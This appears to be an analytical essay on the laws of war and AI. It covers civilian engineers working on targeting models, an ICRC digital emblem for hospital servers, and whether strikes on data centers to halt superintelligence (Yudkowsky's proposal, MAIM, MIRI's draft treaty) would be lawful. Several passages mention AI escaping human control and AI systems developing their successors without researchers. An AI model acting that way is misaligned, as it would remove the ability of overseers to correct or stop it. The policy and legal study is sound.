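Hickey and colleagues warn that an aggressive enemy could treat people who refine targeting models as participants in hostilities. Under the ICRC's criteria, the case for doing so would be much stronger if an engineer adjusted the model for a particular raid. The engineer would normally regain protection from attack once that work ended, so the enemy could not lawfully target them at home a week later.

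UNIDIR expects that more civilian engineers may have to work near the front to maintain military technology. They remain civilians there, but they are at much greater risk from attacks on the equipment and troops around them. If they are authorized to accompany the armed forces, they are entitled to prisoner-of-war status when captured. Employers can help by telling staff which jobs could make them lose their protection from attack and by leaving soldiers to operate targeting software.

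### A digital red cross

Hospital servers have no equivalent of the red cross that hospitals can paint on their roofs. The ICRC is developing a digital emblem, a cryptographically secured marker that other computers can read. It would identify the systems of hospitals, certain humanitarian organizations and other protected bodies. Hickey and colleagues report that the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards, chartered a working group in July 2025, and that a prototype deployment was announced in July 2026.

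The emblem would make existing legal protection easier to see, mainly for military hackers who might otherwise mistake a hospital's server for an army's, but it would not add any new protection. Criminals could read it too, and a ransomware gang might use it to find victims.

The emblem would help less against bombs, since marking a hospital's servers would not stop the building that houses them from being a military objective. Hickey and colleagues acknowledge that the emblem may not solve this dual-use problem. But if an attacker found the marker while checking the site's network, it would know that patients depended on the building and would have to include them in its assessment.

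## Striking data centers to stop AI development

Iran, Russia and Ukraine bombed data centers in wars they were already fighting. Some writers on AI risk want states to be ready to bomb them in peacetime, to stop a company or government from building superintelligence. The attacker's aim would be to prevent a catastrophe rather than to weaken an army, and the law of armed conflict does not clearly provide for that aim.

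### Yudkowsky's airstrike

In a 2023 TIME magazine article, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), made the best-known proposal for striking data centers to stop AI development. He called for an indefinite worldwide ban on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or militaries. If a country outside the agreement built a large cluster of chips, he wrote, other states should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He also wanted nuclear-armed allies to accept some risk of nuclear war to enforce the ban.

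Yudkowsky's reason is that nobody knows how to control an AI much smarter than people and that humanity might not survive a first failure. He argues that such an AI could kill people on the other side of the planet, so a ban would protect nobody if it left out even one country.

Some readers took the article as a call for nuclear strikes or for attacks by individuals. In a later essay, *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, Yudkowsky rejects both. He proposes that states use conventional weapons after diplomacy has failed. He argues that an individual who attacked one company would achieve nothing, because its competitors would buy the chips instead. If North Korea, with about 50 nuclear bombs, were building an unmonitored data center from stolen chips, he thinks the United States and China should tell it explicitly that they will destroy the site unless it shuts the site down. He wants the threat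 to be explicit because wars have started when one side misread another's warnings.

### Sabotage first

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang introduced Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) in their 2025 paper "Superintelligence Strategy". Under MAIM, states would start with spying and covert sabotage, move on to open cyberattacks, and consider bombing data centers only if those failed. The paper also recommends building large data centers far from cities, so that an attack would endanger fewer people.

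The main fear behind MAIM is that a state with sole access to superintelligence could develop weapons that defeat nuclear deterrence. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that rivals could not trust that state's promise to use the technology peacefully. They most want to deter "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems develop their successors without human researchers. They would leave some other red lines vague and clarify them through talks and small acts of sabotage.

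Iskander Rehman and colleagues at the research organization RAND doubt that the threat of sabotage would deter anyone, since a state would lose its program whether it gave in or was sabotaged. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat would still be useful, because a determined rival would have to spend heavily on protection, which would reveal its intentions.

Protecting AI projects from hacking and covert sabotage could make mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) more dangerous. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if projects become very resistant to these methods, deterrence would depend on missile threats alone.

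### MIRI's draft agreement

MIRI's own researchers have proposed the most detailed rules. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and monitor those above 10²². Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s would have to be in a monitored facility. Scher and colleagues consider even a 10 percent chance of human extinction unacceptable, and cite a 2023 survey in which 38 percent of respondents at leading AI conferences put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at least that high.

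Article XII of the draft, "Protective Actions", lets a member state hack a project, seize its chips or destroy its hardware if there is credible evidence that the project is trying to build superintelligence. This applies even to projects in countries that never joined. Except in emergencies, the state must first try measures such as sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council.

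The draft also contains safeguards. The acting state must publish what it is targeting and what would make it stop. It may not use the action to take territory or change a government, and it must stop once the threat is gone. An Executive Council then reviews whether the action was necessary, proportionate and properly targeted.

An earlier draft of *Article XII* required the Council to report its findings to a conference of all member states. The November 2025 version drops that step, which weakens the review. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), the Council initially consists of the United States and China and decides unanimously. Either country could therefore block a finding against its own airstrike, unless the acting state loses its vote.

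### Whether force would be lawful at all

A state that wants to bomb a data center abroad can rely on the host country's consent or on either of the UN Charter's two exceptions to the ban on force, Security Council authorization and self-defense.

Countries that joined MIRI's proposed agreement would arguably consent to Protective Actions by joining. But lawyers dispute whether consent given years earlier still counts if the government objects at the time of the strike. Turkey relied on a 1960 treaty with Cyprus, Greece and Britain when it invaded Cyprus in 1974, but the Security Council demanded an end to foreign military intervention there. A country that never joined the AI agreement would not have consented at all. Members can promise each other not to describe a strike on such a country as aggression, but that country can still treat it as an armed attack and fight back.

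The Security Council could declare a dangerous AI project a threat to peace and authorize force. That takes nine of its fifteen votes and no veto from the five permanent members: China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. A resolution against a North Korean data center is conceivable, but the United States would veto one against a site on its own territory, where most of the largest known AI campuses are.

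The proposals rely most on self-defense. Article 51 of the UN Charter allows it "if an armed attack occurs", and many states also accept force against an imminent attack. Scher and colleagues go much further, arguing that superintelligence anywhere would threaten every country and could arrive too fast for countries to wait. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that states could treat a bid for AI dominance as an act of war.

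A training run is not an armed attack, however dangerous the resulting model might be. To claim that an attack is imminent, a state would need evidence that its rival means to use the model against it soon. The claim is even harder to make if the state fears that the developer will lose control of the model, because then nobody intends an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja expect governments to become more accepting of sabotage as they understand the danger. They may be right, but future acceptance does not make a strike lawful now. The UN Charter also bans threats of unlawful force, so MAIM has a legal problem even if no state carries out a strike.

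### The Osirak precedent

The closest precedent is Israel's airstrike of June 7, 1981, which destroyed Osirak, a nuclear reactor that Iraq was building near Baghdad. Israel claimed self-defense, saying that Iraq would use the reactor to make nuclear weapons. It also said it had to act before the reactor started up, because bombing it later could spread radioactive material over Baghdad.

The Security Council rejected Israel's claim that its 1981 strike on Iraq's Osirak reactor was self-defense. In Resolution 487, it unanimously condemned the attack as a clear violation of the UN Charter and said that Iraq was entitled to redress. It also called the attack a serious threat to the International Atomic Energy Agency's inspection system, which Iraq had accepted. An AI agreement that combined inspections with airstrikes could undermine its own inspections in the same way.

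The United States voted for the resolution, but its ambassador, Jeane Kirkpatrick, stressed that Israel had not exhausted peaceful means. MIRI's requirement to try other measures first would meet that objection, but there would still be no armed attack to justify a strike as self-defense.

Yudkowsky cites Osirak as a precedent and argues that without the strike, Iraq might have had nuclear weapons when it invaded Kuwait in 1990. Political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer has argued that the attack instead pushed Iraq into a more determined secret weapons program. Osirak shows that a state may go unpunished for such a strike, but as a legal precedent it counts against the proposals.

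Scher and colleagues also point to more recent cases, including the Israeli and American strikes on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. The Security Council did not condemn the strikes, but the United States could have vetoed any condemnation, so the lack of condemnation is weak evidence that they were lawful.

The legal case for striking an AI campus is weakest early in a training run, when it is hardest to claim that the threat is imminent. That claim grows stronger as the model nears completion, but a strike comes too late once copies of the finished weights exist elsewhere. Israel faced a similar dilemma in 1981, when it bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor before the reactor began operating, and the UN Security Council condemned the attack.

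### Preventing a catastrophe is not a military advantage

Even if the Security Council authorized a strike, the targeting rules would still apply, so the data center would have to be a lawful target. The Council authorized force in Libya in 2011 to protect civilians, but NATO still had to limit its attacks to military objectives. Instructions that the UN Secretary-General issued in 1999 likewise require UN forces in combat to direct their operations only against combatants and military objectives.

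A strike with the host government's consent would not start a war between states. The rules on police use of force, which are stricter than the laws of war, would then normally apply, and they would rarely allow bombing a building with technicians inside. A government willing to allow a strike could instead order the operator to switch the servers off.

The most serious legal problem for the proposals is the definition of a military objective. Schmitt explains that "military action" means the war-fighting and war-supporting activity of the enemy's forces. A company training a model for commercial use contributes nothing to that activity. Destroying its data center might save everyone on Earth, but it would not weaken the enemy's forces, so the benefit is not a military advantage either.

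The number of lives at stake may support an argument under the UN Charter that force is necessary, but it does not turn a civilian building into a military objective. Even if the site qualified on other grounds, the proportionality rule would weigh civilian harm only against the military gain. The law could therefore allow a state to bomb a data center that runs mediocre targeting software, but not one that trains a model likely to kill everyone.

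The restriction has a purpose, even if its result seems absurd to anyone convinced of the danger. If preventing a grave enough disaster made a site a legitimate target, a government could bomb a foreign virus laboratory because it feared a pandemic, or coal power stations because of climate change. Each government would rely on its own estimate of the risk, and experts disagree about the risk from AI at least as much as they do about the risks from pandemics or climate change.

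### When the army wants the model

The case for treating a data center as a military objective is stronger if the host country's armed forces plan to use the model being trained there. A laboratory that designs missiles can be a military objective before it has delivered one, and the same reasoning could cover a campus training a model for military hacking. Alcala and Nasu's Lieber Institute article cites El Capitan, an American supercomputer that supports nuclear weapons simulations, as an example of computing power with military value.

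The attacker would still need reliable evidence of the army's plans, rather than a general belief that any army would want superintelligence. A contract with a delivery date would help, as would messages showing that officers were directing the training.

This reply supports the case for MAIM much more than Yudkowsky's. MAIM is mainly meant to stop a state from using superintelligence to defeat its rivals, which would make the model a weapon in development. Yudkowsky expects the model to escape everyone's control. The more likely that is, the less the training run looks like a contribution to the host country's military action.

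### What a treaty could change

States can also agree on new rules, under which a country may consent in advance to the destruction of its own banned chips, much as parties to disarmament treaties agree to destroy weapons. It has far less freedom to give up the protection of the people nearby. The Geneva Conventions forbid special agreements that reduce the protection of the people they cover, and parties to Additional Protocol I cannot simply agree to ignore its ban on attacking civilians. Patients in a third country that uses the site have not consented to its destruction either.

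Under MIRI's draft, members minimize harm to civilians and essential services "wherever practical, subject to mission requirements". The law of armed conflict is stricter, because it can require the attacker to abandon the mission. The draft does require Protective Actions to be proportionate, but apparently to the danger from superintelligence. If that danger is human extinction, almost any number of civilian deaths would be proportionate.

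MIRI's draft treaty could put hospitals' software in data centers that might one day become targets. It would move chips into a limited number of monitored facilities and still allow uses such as medical diagnosis, so the software could end up in the same buildings that a government might take over for a banned run. The treaty would be better if it required separate buildings, power supplies and cooling for essential services, which would help patients even if nobody ever used force.

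### A banned model beside hospital software

Suppose a country outside MIRI's agreement has a campus with 100,000 H100s that draws 168 megawatts. One building uses 90,000 of the chips to train a model above the agreement's limit. The other 10,000 run diagnostic software and patient records for hospitals in a separate building, but both buildings share a substation and a cooling plant. If each chip performs about 400 trillion useful operations a second, around 40 percent of its peak, the run crosses the limit quickly:

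90,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴ = 3.6 × 10¹⁹ operations per second

10²⁴ ÷ (3.6 × 10¹⁹) ≈ 28,000 seconds, or about 8 hours

Even a member of the agreement would have 24 hours to admit inspectors, so it could cross the limit before they arrived. But the limit is deliberately cautious. The same chips would need roughly 160 days to complete a training run the size of Grok 4's, about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. Crossing the limit would therefore rarely justify skipping sanctions and diplomacy, unless AI systems at the site were already speeding up their own development.

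If the developer is a commercial company with no military customer, neither building is a lawful target. If reliable evidence shows that the army has ordered the model for use in a war, the training building probably becomes one. The hospital building stays civilian, though the shared substation and cooling plant may also be lawful targets because they serve the training. Destroying them would stop the hospitals' software too, and the attacker would have to count any patients likely to die as a result.

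The military gain depends on whether the developer has a recent checkpoint and can use an equal number of spare chips at another campus. If so, it could resume training within days, and a strike that killed patients for so short a delay would be hard to justify. Without spare chips, rebuilding could take 14 to 32 months under the earlier assumptions, or much longer if the coalition blocked chip exports.

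### Cutting power, seizing chips and sending inspectors

MIRI describes an escalation from sanctions through cyber operations to seizing or disabling hardware. Several of these steps could stop the training at the hypothetical campus with less harm than bombing it.

Cutting the grid supply would leave the campus dependent on its generators. At full power they would burn:

168,000 kW × 24 hours × 0.27 liters ≈ 1.1 million liters a day

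That is about 31 tanker trucks a day, so the operator could not keep training for long if its fuel suppliers also stopped deliveries. The hospitals' chips need only a tenth of the power, so a one-day supply for the whole campus would run them for ten days. The operator would have to stop training first, though, and it might keep training and cut off the hospitals instead. A campus with its own gas turbines would be unaffected until someone cut off the gas.

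A foreign supplier that stops selling electricity or fuel does not use force, whereas a state that bombs the substation does.

Seizing the chips would leave the hospitals' servers running and let investigators look for copies of the model. But 90,000 H100s fill about 11,250 eight-chip servers, which together weigh nearly 1,500 tonnes. Police could remove them over several days if the government cooperated; otherwise, foreign troops would have to invade and hold the site. Intercepting chips before they reach the campus is far easier.

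Inspectors could establish whether a banned training run is taking place, which would prevent a mistaken strike. Under MIRI's draft agreement, an inspection needs the Executive Council's unanimous approval, so the United States or China could block one on its own territory. A country outside the agreement has no duty to admit inspectors, but it might admit them in return for an end to sanctions.

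| Measure | Likely delay to the model | Civilian harm | Risk of escalation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bombing the campus | Days with a checkpoint and spare chips elsewhere; 14 months or more without spare chips | Deaths on site; hospitals lose services and perhaps records | High |
| Cutting the power | As long as the cut lasts, unless training moves | Low if generators keep the hospital building running | Low if suppliers do it; high if a foreign state uses force |
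| Seizing the chips | Until the country finds other chips | Low if hospital servers stay | Low with consent; very high without |
| Inspection and an agreed pause | As long as the country cooperates | Little or none | Low |

According to the table, inspection and supply cuts are preferable to a strike where they work. In Yudkowsky's North Korean example, they have failed and the target has nuclear weapons. He doubts that North Korea would retaliate with those weapons, but he would accept the risk.

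A rough calculation shows what that position depends on. Suppose a strike adds a 5 percent chance of a nuclear war that would kill 800 million people:

5% × 800 million = 40 million expected deaths

To offset an expected 40 million deaths, the strike must lower the chance that all of the world's 8 billion people die by half a percentage point. If the campus alone posed a 10 percent risk of extinction and the strike ended that risk, the reduction would be 20 times what is needed. If the developer resumed work elsewhere within a week, the strike might not lower the risk at all, and the danger of nuclear war would remain.

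The case for an airstrike is therefore strongest when the country has no other chips on which to continue AI development. That would normally require a coalition that controls almost the whole chip supply, and such a coalition would have had chances to stop the campus before the chips arrived.
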